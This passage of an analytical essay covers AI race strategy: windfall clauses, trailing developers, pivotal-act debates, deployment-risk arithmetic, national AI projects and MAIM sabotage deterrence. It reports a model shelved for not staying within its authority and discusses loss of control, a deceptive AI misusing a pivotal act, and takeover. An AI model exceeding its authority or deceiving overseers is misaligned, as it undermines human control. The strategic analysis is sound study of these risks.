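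The money would go to people in general rather than to the losing firms. That could lower enmity, in the 2013 model's sense, for a founder who mainly worries about what a rival's victory would do to the world. It would do little for B's investors, who would lose their stake in B and receive the same share of the windfall as everyone else.

The main objection is that nobody may be able to make the firm pay. A firm with profits on that scale could hide them in subsidiaries, spend them on chips before they counted as profit, or move to a country that wouldn't enforce the promise. If it had a decisive strategic advantage, it could ignore the courts. The clause can therefore work only while the winner is immensely rich but still has to obey the law. That could last for some time, since a company could ruin its competitors long before it could defy a government.

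OpenAI's own profit-sharing promise failed because the company renegotiated it before the enormous profits arrived, without having to defy a court. Under the old structure, investors' returns were capped and the nonprofit had a right to everything above the cap. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap, and the Attorneys General agreed not to object. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* argues that the cap might eventually have brought the nonprofit trillions of dollars. The nonprofit instead got its 26 percent stake, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the price rose enough.

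Anthropic announced on 18 October 2026 that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a fund for the public good, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic hadn't disclosed. A tenfold rise in value could add another 10 percent of the shares if each 50 percent rise is measured from the previous one, or another 36 percent if each is measured as half of the original baseline.

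Anthropic would own the fund itself, and the plan still needed stockholders' approval, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. The promised shares already exist, unlike a windfall. But the larger contribution after a runaway success is at the board's discretion, so a rival can't count on it when deciding how fast to race.

### Absorption without a promise

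Most trailing developers would have to rely on the market. Suppose a trailing developer, B, is halfway through a nine-month run when the leader, A, releases something much better. B can't recover what it has already spent, so it should compare what the finished model will earn with what the remaining four and a half months will cost. If B could rent out its chips for $200 million a month, finishing the run would cost it $900 million in lost rent alone. Finishing would still make sense if the model would earn $2 billion, but if A's release cuts that to $500 million, B would do better to abandon the run and rent its chips to A.

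B's backers may force the decision before the figures are clear. Mint's *How OpenAI lost its AI crown* describes the pressure on OpenAI after it fell behind Anthropic commercially in 2026. Some investors hedged by putting money into Anthropic, and OpenAI's sales staff offered discounts to win business customers. Price cuts could have won back more of the market, but they would have reduced the profit margins that investors were watching before a possible share sale.

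OpenAI survived this comfortably. 新智元 reports that by October it was raising about $30 billion at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion, and that investors saw the round partly as an attempt to tie up money that might otherwise go to Anthropic. Being second raised OpenAI's costs but didn't end its training. But Anthropic's advantage was modest and mostly commercial, so investors could reasonably bet that OpenAI would recover. That would be a much worse bet if the leader had a superintelligence.

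The clearest case of a trailing developer leaving the frontier is Inflection, an American start-up that raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and was training models to compete with OpenAI's. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and paid about $650 million, largely to license its models. The rest of the company turned to software for businesses and stopped trying to build the next generation of frontier models. Losing the people who would have carried out the next training run was enough to cause this, so Microsoft didn't need to buy Inflection or its chips.

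The larger deals of 2026 were mostly ordinary consolidation. In February, SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. Elon Musk controlled both companies, and xAI kept training its Grok models under a richer parent. In September, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face mainly hosts other developers' models and wasn't in the race to superintelligence. Trailing developers depend on it for open-weight models, but Nvidia sells chips, so it has good reason to want many customers training.

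OpenAI responded to SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which makes a tool for writing software, by announcing in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. It proposed 12 November as the date. This case comes a little closer to starving a rival of resources, because Cursor stood to lose an important supplier over who owned it. But its new owner trains its own models, so the dispute threatened a product's supply of models without ending a rival's training run.

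A company can also shelve a model without having lost to a rival. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, then announced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026. The same month, reports emerged that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests found that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authority. Both companies remained at the frontier, and OpenAI shelved the release because of its own model's behaviour, not a rival's success.

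Competitors also rent chips to each other while continuing to train their own models. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Google competes with Anthropic but profits from its growth, both as a chip supplier and as a part owner. Google wasn't giving up its own frontier models to free chips for Anthropic, so the lease wasn't a sign of surrender.

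A dominant leader could end such leases. In another endgame Altman described to his staff, a company whose AI can improve itself becomes so rich that it cuts every rival off from the chips used for training. He compared this to melting "everyone else's GPUs" and called the outcome terrible. To cut rivals off with money alone, the leader would have to outbid everyone at every supplier, including suppliers like Google that want the chips for their own models.

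## Plans for the first developer to stop all others, from 2022

Altman told his staff it would be terrible if one company disabled everyone else's chips. In 2022, some AI safety researchers were arguing that the first careful developer should do roughly that.

These plans address a real problem, which is that developer A's precautions do not make developer B's AI safe. If A builds a superintelligence that does what A wants, and six months later B carelessly finishes one that kills everyone, A's precautions have gained humanity only six months. A therefore needs to stop B, persuade B not to finish, protect the world from B's AI, or stay so far ahead that B's AI can do little damage.

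### Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's answer was a *pivotal act*, a single large action by the first developer that keeps anyone else from building dangerous AI. The case he made for it in 2022 comes down to six steps:

1. A sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so nobody can learn from the first serious mistake.
2. Chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. Two years after the first developer becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to.
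3. If the leading developers all hold back, they only postpone this, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.
4. Building a weak, harmless AI doesn't help, because it won't stop a careless developer from building a dangerous one six months later.
5. Any AI that could stop every other developer is powerful enough to be dangerous itself. If a gentler measure would do, people could take it today without waiting for AI.
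6. So while only one or a few developers have AGI, they must get it to carry out one huge task safely, and that task must stop everybody else.

His usual example was destroying the world's GPUs, the chips that developers train AI on. He said he didn't recommend this and used it only to show how powerful the AI would have to be. He thought every real candidate was too far outside acceptable politics to discuss.

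Yudkowsky said he would accept an AI that carried out the pivotal act with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thought nobody was on course to build even that. A developer could practise on weaker AIs, but it would have to get the act right the first time, with an AI more capable than any it had tested.

The second step still looks sound, since the leading developers are now only months apart. The fifth is much weaker. Governments are already able to close most of the world's large data centres, but they haven't agreed to do it. A weak AI can't force them to agree, but it might frighten them into agreeing.

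### Critch's objections

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote that he had heard this kind of argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom weren't joking. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let other projects keep running, one of them would probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denied that the first developer must therefore use its own AI to disable the rest. He argued that a company will probably develop other startling abilities long before it has AGI, and that it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who can then help regulate the technology.

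Most of his objections concern what such a plan does to a laboratory years before it has the technology to carry the plan out. The laboratory has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions won't want to work with them. As the team grows, its members start to suspect one another of disloyalty. If they do obtain a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves.

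Departing staff would also tell other laboratories about the plan. Those laboratories would fear for their property and even their staff's physical safety, and would take more risks to finish first. In the 2013 race model's terms, a team's enmity would surely rise if it learned that a rival planned to destroy its hardware, and a close race would become more dangerous.

Critch also worried that developer A might be wrong to trust its AI, and that a pivotal act would give a deceptive AI both the means and the permission to do enormous damage.

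In a second post that June, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed getting the same protection from many institutions, each doing part of the work. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Several states and companies would design, build and install the parts. Critch claimed that this was safer to attempt than one laboratory's plan to change the whole world at once, though not that it would succeed. He also thought it would be easier to staff, because a chief executive who hires people willing to break into other companies for the greater good has to worry that they will eventually do the same to his.

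### What his critics replied

In the comments on Critch's second post, Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded less frightening than destroying GPUs only because it was vague. He asked how its operators would monitor every computer in the world and what they would do to a country that refused. These are fair questions, because a network that can shut down any computer has the same reach whether one company or fifty states built it. The two cases differ in who agreed to the network and who can turn it off.

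Another commenter argued that a careful laboratory that renounces pivotal acts may become less dangerous itself but leave the world in more danger from careless ones. The commenter compared this to American regulators holding back new tests early in the Covid pandemic, which limited the harm from bad tests but did much more harm by causing a shortage. They also expected careful laboratories to already be slower than careless ones, and feared that if nobody felt able to discuss pivotal acts, somebody would improvise one at the last minute. They preferred less destructive pivotal acts, such as making fast-running emulations of the best human thinkers, which could monitor AI projects and intervene narrowly.

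A reader of Critch's first post objected that "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan. People who favour pivotal acts mostly agree that regulation would be better, but they don't believe anyone can persuade governments in time. Another sceptic of pivotal acts estimated a chance of about 2 to 5 percent that one would turn out to be the solution. He attributed the dispute to different beliefs about whether AI advances in sudden jumps and how likely disaster is if nobody does anything drastic.

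Since then, American officials and legislators have moved further towards controlling AI than the pessimists expected, without any laboratory having to attack another. But none of their measures would stop AI progress worldwide, and according to Yudkowsky's third step, anything less only gives people more time.

### Karnofsky's deployment problem

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, called the leader's dilemma the *deployment problem*. If the leader pushes AI forward too fast, it may cause a catastrophe, but if it goes too slowly, somebody less cautious may cause one. Karnofsky was then a grant-maker and now works at Anthropic (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*), which faces this dilemma itself.

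In a longer analysis the same year, he imagined a company called Magma that expects to build extremely powerful AI within a year and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to use something comparable. He called the danger of using an AI that Magma can't trust *action risk*, and the danger of waiting while others advance *inaction risk*. He also imagined an international agency that tracks AI projects and tries to stop the dangerous ones. It might be anything from a private charity to a body set up by treaty.

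Magma has several options, and the best one depends on how far it trusts its AI and how close its rivals are.

| Option | When it helps most |
|---|---|
| More work on making its own AI trustworthy | Before Magma can trust its AI, while rivals are still some way behind |
| Deals or mergers with other developers | Once others can see that Magma will probably get there first |
| Sharing safety methods and evidence of danger | At every stage, but only with careful developers if the information would also speed up their work |
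| Monitoring AI projects | At every stage, and more thoroughly once trustworthy AI can do the watching |
| Defence, such as finding and repairing security holes | Once Magma has trustworthy AI and rivals don't yet have anything as powerful |
| Helping governments restrict dangerous projects | When even the best defence looks unable to contain them |

The last row is the only one in which anyone stops B by force. Governments do it, possibly by military means, with Magma advising and supplying them. Karnofsky allowed that Magma might have to use an AI it knew to be risky because a rival was about to use a worse one. He considered this a last resort, because any developer will tend to think the world is better off if that developer acts first.

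Sharing safety information is harder than the table suggests, because it often also helps developers make AI more powerful. Magma also has to keep improving its AI throughout, so that its trusted systems stay ahead of everyone else's untrusted ones. B would find it hard to distinguish this continued improvement from an ordinary attempt to win.

### Whether defence could be enough

If A could make the world safe against B's AI, it could leave B alone. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that strong defensive AI might reduce the need for pauses, which are hard to negotiate. Like Sotala, it notes that attackers have often had the advantage.

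One reader of Critch's first post was more hopeful, suggesting that A's AI could develop vaccines against engineered diseases, deter attacks by threatening to shut down any AI that started one, and help rivals settle their disputes. A would also have more money and better technology than B, so defence could succeed even if attacking was somewhat easier. But the reader then acknowledged that safety work takes time and money, so a careful developer might lose its lead.

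Defence probably works much better against some threats than others. A's AI could find and repair a software weakness within hours, though the repair is useless until people install it. A reader of *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a later plan for the same imaginary company, suggested requiring critical businesses to adopt AI security tools as soon as they become available. Biological attacks are much harder to deal with, because factories have to make vaccines and people have to inject them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about relying on defence because biological weapons seem much easier to build than to defend against.

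*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argued in 2024 that, without a pivotal act, AGI will spread to many owners and whichever of them attacks first will probably win. The first group to control an AGI can foresee this, so it will probably attempt a pivotal act even if it is risky. This reasoning depends heavily on attack beating defence. If the first group could survive a first strike and hit back, a rival would gain much less by attacking, and the first group would have less reason to strike in advance.

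### Whether to wait or act

An example with invented numbers shows how the two risks trade off. Using A's AI now carries a 20 percent chance of disaster. Six more months of safety work would cut that to 10 percent. But B has a 30 percent chance of finishing during those six months, and B's AI has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. The example assumes that whoever finishes first with a safe AI then stops the other.

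Act now: 20%

Wait: (0.3 × 40%) + (0.7 × 10%) = 19%

Waiting is slightly better. If B's chance of finishing first is *p*, the risk of waiting is 10% + (*p* × 30%), which reaches 20% when *p* is one third. If *p* is higher than that, A should act now.

A could also wait less than six months. If its own risk falls steadily and B is equally likely to finish at any moment, then after three months A's risk is about 14 percent and B has had about a 16 percent chance of finishing. The total risk is then 18.4 percent, slightly lower than with either of the original choices.

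These results assume that a safe AI stops the other project. The next table keeps the same numbers but changes what the first safe AI can do about the second developer.

| Effect of the first safe AI on the other developer | Risk if A acts now | Risk if A waits six months | Value of *p* above which A should act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops it | 20% | 19% | 33% |
| Halves its risk | 36% | 32.5% | 53% |
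| None | 52% | 46% | None |

In the bottom row, both developers eventually use their AIs, so it makes no difference who goes first. A should always take the extra six months because it gains nothing by hurrying. In the top row, the power to stop B cuts the total risk by more than half, which is Yudkowsky's point. But that power is also A's only reason to hurry, and it gives B the same reason to hurry, which is much of what worried Critch.

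A can also choose wrongly by underestimating its own risk. Suppose B has a 40 percent chance of finishing first, and A's true risk is 30 percent now and 15 percent in six months, but A believes its original figures of 20 and 10. A calculates that waiting would carry a 22 percent risk, so it acts at once. The true risk of acting is 30 percent, while waiting would have carried only 25. B may be making the same calculation about A, with each developer convinced that it is the careful one.

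Nobody knows the real numbers. In 2026 lectures, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50 percent if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, stressing that any such figure is a subjective opinion. A more reckless rival makes it rational for a careful leader to take more risk. For example, if B's risk is 50 percent instead of 40, A should act now if B's chance of finishing first is above 25 percent.

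*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* treats the same choice as continuous. Humanity faces a yearly risk of extinction from other causes, *h*, which a safe superintelligence would remove. Safety research reduces the superintelligence's own risk at a yearly rate *d*. The best time to go ahead is when that risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *d*). If *h* is 0.1 percent and *d* is 10 percent, that is about 1 percent.

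Someone who cares mainly about their own survival will use a larger *h*. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would go ahead at a risk of up to about 9 percent. If researchers published a technique that cut the risk from 12 to 8 percent, it would go ahead immediately, although humanity would do better to wait. A company that saw a 20 percent yearly chance of a rival shutting it down, and thought this as bad as extinction, would accept a risk of up to 67 percent. Few companies can be that desperate, but the formula shows why a leader that threatens to shut down its rivals should expect them to gamble.

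### Who may end someone else's lawful research

B's training run will usually be legal. If A breaks into B's data centre to stop it, A commits a crime even if A is right about the danger. A can also hardly be impartial when judging whether a competitor is too dangerous to continue.

Critch objected to AI developers planning and building the means to destroy hardware. He did not object to having those means for an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet or a country developing one unsafely. When a reader complained that his phrase about "legitimate" regulation mixed several different objections, he agreed and rewrote it to refer to a broad base of consenting participants.

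Consent can be hard to get, and a treaty binds only the states that sign it. Karnofsky's hypothetical agency relies mostly on being right so often that governments follow its advice, and building that reputation would take years.

When a company shuts down every rival, outsiders can't tell from the shutdown itself whether it wants to save the world or rule it, and its leaders may not know either. Outsiders can still ask beforehand whether anyone else approved the plan, who could reverse it, and whether the company would stop its own training too. Stopping its own training is the hardest of these to fake, because the company would have to give up the lead it worked for. If it halts everyone else and keeps improving its own AI, it gets all the benefits of winning, whatever its motives. Rivals also have less to fear from a halt that leaves the company no further ahead.

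By 2025, Barnett and Scher, researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, were recommending a halt of that kind. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional systems needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually to use it. The halt might last for decades. Their plan relies on the exception in Yudkowsky's third step, that restraint could work if progress stopped worldwide, and it doesn't require anyone to trust a superintelligence first.

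Barnett and Scher compared the halt with an American national project that races to build advanced AI and then takes sole control of its development worldwide. They rated the national project as high risk for loss of control, war and locking in something terrible, such as a permanent global dictatorship. They rated the halt as low risk for the first two and medium for the third, the same rating they gave today's light regulation for that risk. These are their own judgements, and their institute believes uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Somebody less worried about that would find the halt less attractive. The medium rating is still a significant concession, because any body that can find and stop every large training run on Earth has a power that a future government could abuse.

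Others now hope for something short of a complete halt. Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself, argued for slowing down now, until developers and governments have the security and institutions to slow down more later. Kokotajlo has proposed a slowdown that states would enforce. 80,000 Hours' interview with him, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, discusses at length how the plan would keep power from concentrating.

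According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. One proposed measure would have companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and development. Such an American law would apply to both A and B and leave both in business. It would not slow a foreign developer that no longer needed American discoveries.

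## Governments in the race: national projects and threatened sabotage, 2024 to 2026

A government that can't slow a foreign developer by law can try to outrun it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for doing so in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the United States and its democratic allies had to reach superintelligence before China, because states that had it would completely dominate states that didn't.

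Aschenbrenner's main illustration was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expected superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. If AI improved itself very quickly, a few months might be enough.

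Staying that far ahead is difficult because a trailing rival that also speeds up can catch up much sooner, as Kokotajlo found with his own similar argument. The coalition also had decades to manufacture its weapons. Aschenbrenner expected robot factories to solve that problem, but building the factories would itself take time.

He wanted a lead for safety too. A country two years ahead could spend six months making its AI trustworthy, while a country two months ahead would have no time to spare. He thought a treaty was fanciful because either side could break out of it too easily. Instead, he wanted the United States to win and then enforce safety rules on everyone else. It had done this with nuclear technology by offering help with peaceful uses to countries that stayed out of the arms race. Under his plan, other countries would get some of the benefits of superintelligence but couldn't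 build their own.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman wrote that the idea of racing to AGI was gaining influence in American politics but had done little to change policy, which still aimed at a general technological advantage over China.

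### How a national project would absorb private runs

The original Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American GDP, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The same share of a $30 trillion economy would be $120 billion, less than a quarter of the investment associated with OpenAI's Stargate programme alone. In a national AI project, the government's money would therefore matter less than its power to make competing companies combine.

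Suppose developers A and B are American and developer C is Chinese. The least coercive way for the US government to combine A's and B's work is to pay A to train its next model at a guarded site and hire B to supply staff, tests or components. B can refuse, so it will give up its own training run only if the contract is worth more to it than finishing the run.

Emergency powers remove that choice. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 American law, lets the president make companies fill government orders before anyone else's. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a project that uses the act to send AI chips to a compound in the desert. B would keep its half-trained model, but the chips it was waiting for would go to the project.

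A government could also pool chips that companies already have. If companies A and B own equal clusters and are both halfway through nine-month runs, giving A the use of B's cluster would let A finish in a little over two months instead of four and a half, assuming the work divides perfectly, but B's model would stay half-trained.

Nationalisation goes furthest, because it gives the government ownership of the companies and their weights. An American president would probably need Congress for that, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills on his own authority. Staff could also quit after the government took over. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that such a project would need top researchers, a large share of whom are Chinese nationals, and the government would have to trust them or do without them.

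Combining the companies would end the race between A and B. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that each doubling of chips adds a little over three months to a lead, so four equal American laboratories could also gain about six and a half months on China by pooling their chips. One guarded site might be easier to protect than several companies. Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal an automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion.

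But Katzke and Futerman warn that extreme security could deter the best researchers, and that centralising the work at one site would expose all of it to a single attack. If the project relied on a flawed safety method, no independent American laboratory at the frontier would have tried a different one.

A merger that ended the race at home could also make the race with China worse. China's government might tolerate American companies that compete for customers but see a state project as preparation for conquest. In the 2013 race model, a merger that doubled both the American lead and Chinese enmity would not make anyone safer, because the two effects would cancel out. A single project looks best if China is already racing as hard as it can, and worst if the project persuades China to start.

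### Why a nuclear deterrent is hard to defeat

Unlike Iraq, China and Russia have nuclear weapons, and a better army isn't enough to dominate a country that can destroy cities in response. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States might win an all-out war with China but wouldn't risk losing a major American city to do it. To escape that risk, an attacker has to destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them in flight.

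Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of superiority. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn nuclear deterrence, leaving rivals at the winner's mercy.

Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would probably provide the monopoly. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could disable them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile.

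The attacker would need an extraordinarily high success rate against each warhead. If the defender has 100 warheads, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying or intercepting each one, independently of the rest, the chance that none gets through is only 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per warhead it is about 90 percent, which still leaves a one in ten chance of at least one nuclear explosion. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole operation, so it would have to trust its AI's prediction that the attack would work.

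In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI will end nuclear powers' vulnerability to one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports his view that the threatened state could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. For instance, a country worried about its submarines might build more launchers and decoys. Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by assumption, nobody can yet conceive of.

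Not all the philosophers and political scientists who study AI races find this reassuring. *Triple Risk*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, argues that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is fair, but it doesn't show that any particular deterrent would fail. Fearon's doubts are most convincing for the first years after someone builds a superintelligence, when factories would still have to produce new sensors and interceptors.

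Mistaken fears could start a war even if Fearon is right. In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state might act on incomplete information and strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. The Cold War powers reached a fairly stable standoff only after long work on strategy and diplomacy, whereas AI could change the balance within weeks or months.

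### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argued that two assumptions behind the case for racing imply that even the winner of a race is in great danger. The assumptions, which they accepted for the sake of argument, are that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first.

A rival that shares these assumptions has good reason to attack before the leader finishes. It might launch a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping the leader wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

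They see only three ways for the leader to avoid this. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the leader has nobody to race against. The leader might hide the project, but it would struggle to conceal such large data centres and power supplies. Or its rivals might believe they can still win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Espionage makes this worse. If rivals can steal the leader's work, its lead disappears, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

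A larger lead gives the United States more time to work on safety, but it also makes its rivals more desperate. That is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's hope of a comfortable lead.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. An AI that can defeat every foreign army can also defeat its owner's army. It would probably have to improve extremely fast to give its owner such an advantage, since rivals could match or interrupt slower progress, and fast improvement leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling it. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of 10 percent or more.

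Even a project that avoided war and kept control of its AI could destroy democracy at home. The few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their own country that the country had over others, so they could stage a coup much more easily. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but an obedient AI wouldn't unless its builders had designed it to, and working out which orders it should refuse would be hard in a secret, hurried project.

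Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing is a *trust dilemma*, in which both states prefer joint restraint to any other outcome and each races only if it expects the other to. The table shows one state's payoffs, using their illustrative numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival races, the state does slightly better by racing too. If the rival holds back, the state does much better by holding back, because even an uncontested victory brings the dangers just described. Changing the 2 to 12 would turn the table into a prisoner's dilemma like the one Miller described, and each state would then race even if it were certain the other wouldn't.

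How much one side must trust its rival before holding back depends on the payoffs. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back has an expected payoff of 10*q* and racing has one of 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better when *q* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman use similar reasoning to argue that even far from perfect inspections could be good enough.

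In another, much less encouraging example from the paper, the United States believes that building a superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building one if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China wouldn't build one.

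That example leaves out war and coups. If racing carried a 50 percent risk of an equally bad outcome, the United States would need only a little over 50 percent confidence that it could trust China. It would also need less trust if losing were less terrible: at the original 10 percent risk, it would need just over 80 percent confidence if it thought a Chinese superintelligence was half as bad as losing control. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also found that adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

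Inspectors need enough access to catch cheating, but too much access would reveal military secrets. Research on arms control suggests that treaties work best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and the economy doesn't depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would fit this description because it would need the largest data centres. They admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change that. Their view is also doubtful today because companies sell their most advanced models to ordinary customers, so an inspector may be unable to tell the next product from a superintelligence project.

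### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They didn't expect governments to keep a voluntary pause, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger one. They thought threats would work better, arguing that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance before it finishes, so no state should expect to succeed. They called this deterrence *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claimed that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

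In the plans for a pivotal act, the leader stops everyone else. Under MAIM, a state that has fallen behind stops the leader.

The trailing state first has to see enough of the leader's work to recognise a dangerous project. Spies can supply some of this information. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to admit inspectors, because a state that can show its data centre only serves customers gives rivals less reason to attack it. They suggest that AI systems could inspect data centres on site and report only whether the project is keeping to agreed limits.

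The trailing state also has to be able to do damage. Its options escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary and that the leader can't easily protect itself. Putting a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

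Finally, the leader has to believe that its rival will act. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assumes that if only the United States has superintelligence, China will expect near-total disempowerment, with either the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power. A country that expected only to be somewhat poorer would be unlikely to risk a war. So a leader that offers its rivals a tolerable future also makes their threats of sabotage less believable. The leader must also believe that its rivals will leave it alone if it stops, or it gains nothing by stopping.

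Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a training run for the start of a general war. They propose building large data centres far from cities and having states agree not to fortify the centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences that could have undermined deterrence. They also want tighter control of chips, to prevent groups that might not respond to threats from running dangerous projects. They intend the standoff to buy time for better inspections and don't expect it to last for decades.

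### Objections to MAIM

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that fully automated AI research could take one country to superintelligence before the other caught up. That is possible, but it makes MAIM depend on the same kind of sudden acceleration that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments required.

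Automated research is also MAIM's clearest red line. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is plainly justified once a huge number of AIs are designing the next generation without human help. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that this stage might last only days or weeks, too short for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that it would last months to years according to most projections, and that inspections would let states set earlier limits if necessary.

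They also argued that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't defined the threshold, and no rival seems willing to test it. But people notice at once when a power grid fails, whereas AI takes over research gradually and inside private companies, and it already does some of the work at the leading laboratories. A nervous rival would probably decide that the line had been crossed well before the leader did.

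Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND worried that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Brundage explains that good intelligence is hard to get because even a complete inventory of chips wouldn't show who really controlled them, what they were computing or how good the algorithms were.

Suppose one large project in 20 is dangerous, and a spy agency judges any project correctly 90 percent of the time. Out of 200 projects, it would flag nine of the ten dangerous ones and 19 of the 190 harmless ones. If the state attacked every flagged project, about two thirds of its targets would be harmless.

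Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that poor visibility is dangerous, but said that any race to superintelligence has this problem and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to be more open. They are right that the danger comes from the race, but a government that has publicly threatened sabotage will find it harder to wait for better evidence, since waiting makes its threat look empty.

Wildeford and Delaney also pointed out that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the risk of sabotage can deter a project whoever is responsible. Yet they also want early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends covert attacks partly because training is so unpredictable that sabotage can look like an ordinary failure. A developer that blames a failed run on bad luck will start another, so an unnoticed attack can delay a project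 without warning its owner to stop.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher who had earlier criticised MAIM with two colleagues, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja don't answer this directly, but they argue that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If so, a saboteur wouldn't have to hit every site. But a country that fears sabotage still has a reason to spread its work among several companies, whereas a Manhattan Project would concentrate it.

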